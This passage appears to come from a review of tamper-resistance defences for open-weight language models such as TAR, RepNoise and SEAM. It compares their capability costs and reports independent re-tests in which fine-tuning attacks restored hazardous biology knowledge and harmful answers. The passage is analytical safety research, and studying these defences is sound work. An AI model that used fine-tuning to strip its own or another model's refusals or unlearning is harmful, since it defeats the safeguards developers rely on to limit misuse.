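When a defence reduces a model's ability, it affects every user, including the great majority who never fine-tune the model. TAR causes a large loss. Protecting against misuse in biology lowered Llama's accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is nearly a third of its margin over guessing. The average loss from protecting against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was 10.6 points. TamperBench found a larger loss on a harder test.

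The developer can accept less resistance to keep more capability. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance a quarter of the weight, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, but its hazardous biology score after attack was 39.9% instead of 35.2%. That looks like a better trade-off, at least against the attacks they tried.

TAR gives refusals little protection for the capability it sacrifices. It lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3 and reduced harmful answers after attack by only about nine percentage points. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most damaging fine-tuning lowered the score on the same test by 1.38 points. The models differ, but a defence that lowers the score by 1.8 points may well harm a model's conversational ability more than removing its refusals would. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight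 models.

SEAM lowered average ability by less than a point, which suggests that a defence need not weaken the model so much. Most of that evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, though. The one test of written answers came after the models had received further harmless fine-tuning, and the SEAM model scored 43.7 to the original's 40.4.

### Reported and independently tested resistance

Developers usually test their own defences, and outsiders have found those defences much less resistant. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the published TAR model and another defence, RepNoise, against the kind of attack that each one's developers claimed it could withstand. With small changes to the tests, the TAR model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, supposedly close to guessing, often recovered to over 60%. In some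 runs, the RepNoise model became almost as harmful as the undefended one.

Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues found that the information could return after training on unrelated material, so the defences had probably not removed it. They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The updated TAR model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of tasks, and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama refused.

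Averaging results across attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. If 26 of 28 attacks leave a model's accuracy on hazardous questions at 25% and the other two restore it to 70%, the average is about 28%. The defence then looks nearly perfect, but an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their work in response. They found hazardous material in the data they had used to preserve the model's ability, and a bug that had made the test attacks too similar to the training attacks. They retrained the models and confirmed that resistance to long attacks varies from run to run. The revised abstract claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps of fine-tuning, down from up to 5,000 in the original paper.

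Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Examples and steps aren't directly comparable, because one step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. The re-tests of individual models are therefore better evidence of a gap than this comparison.

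Qi and colleagues still see some value in these defences, which may raise an attacker's costs or stop honest users from removing safeguards by accident. They want developers to state a defence's limits as makers of safes do. One common rating means that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent protection for language models may be weak. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.
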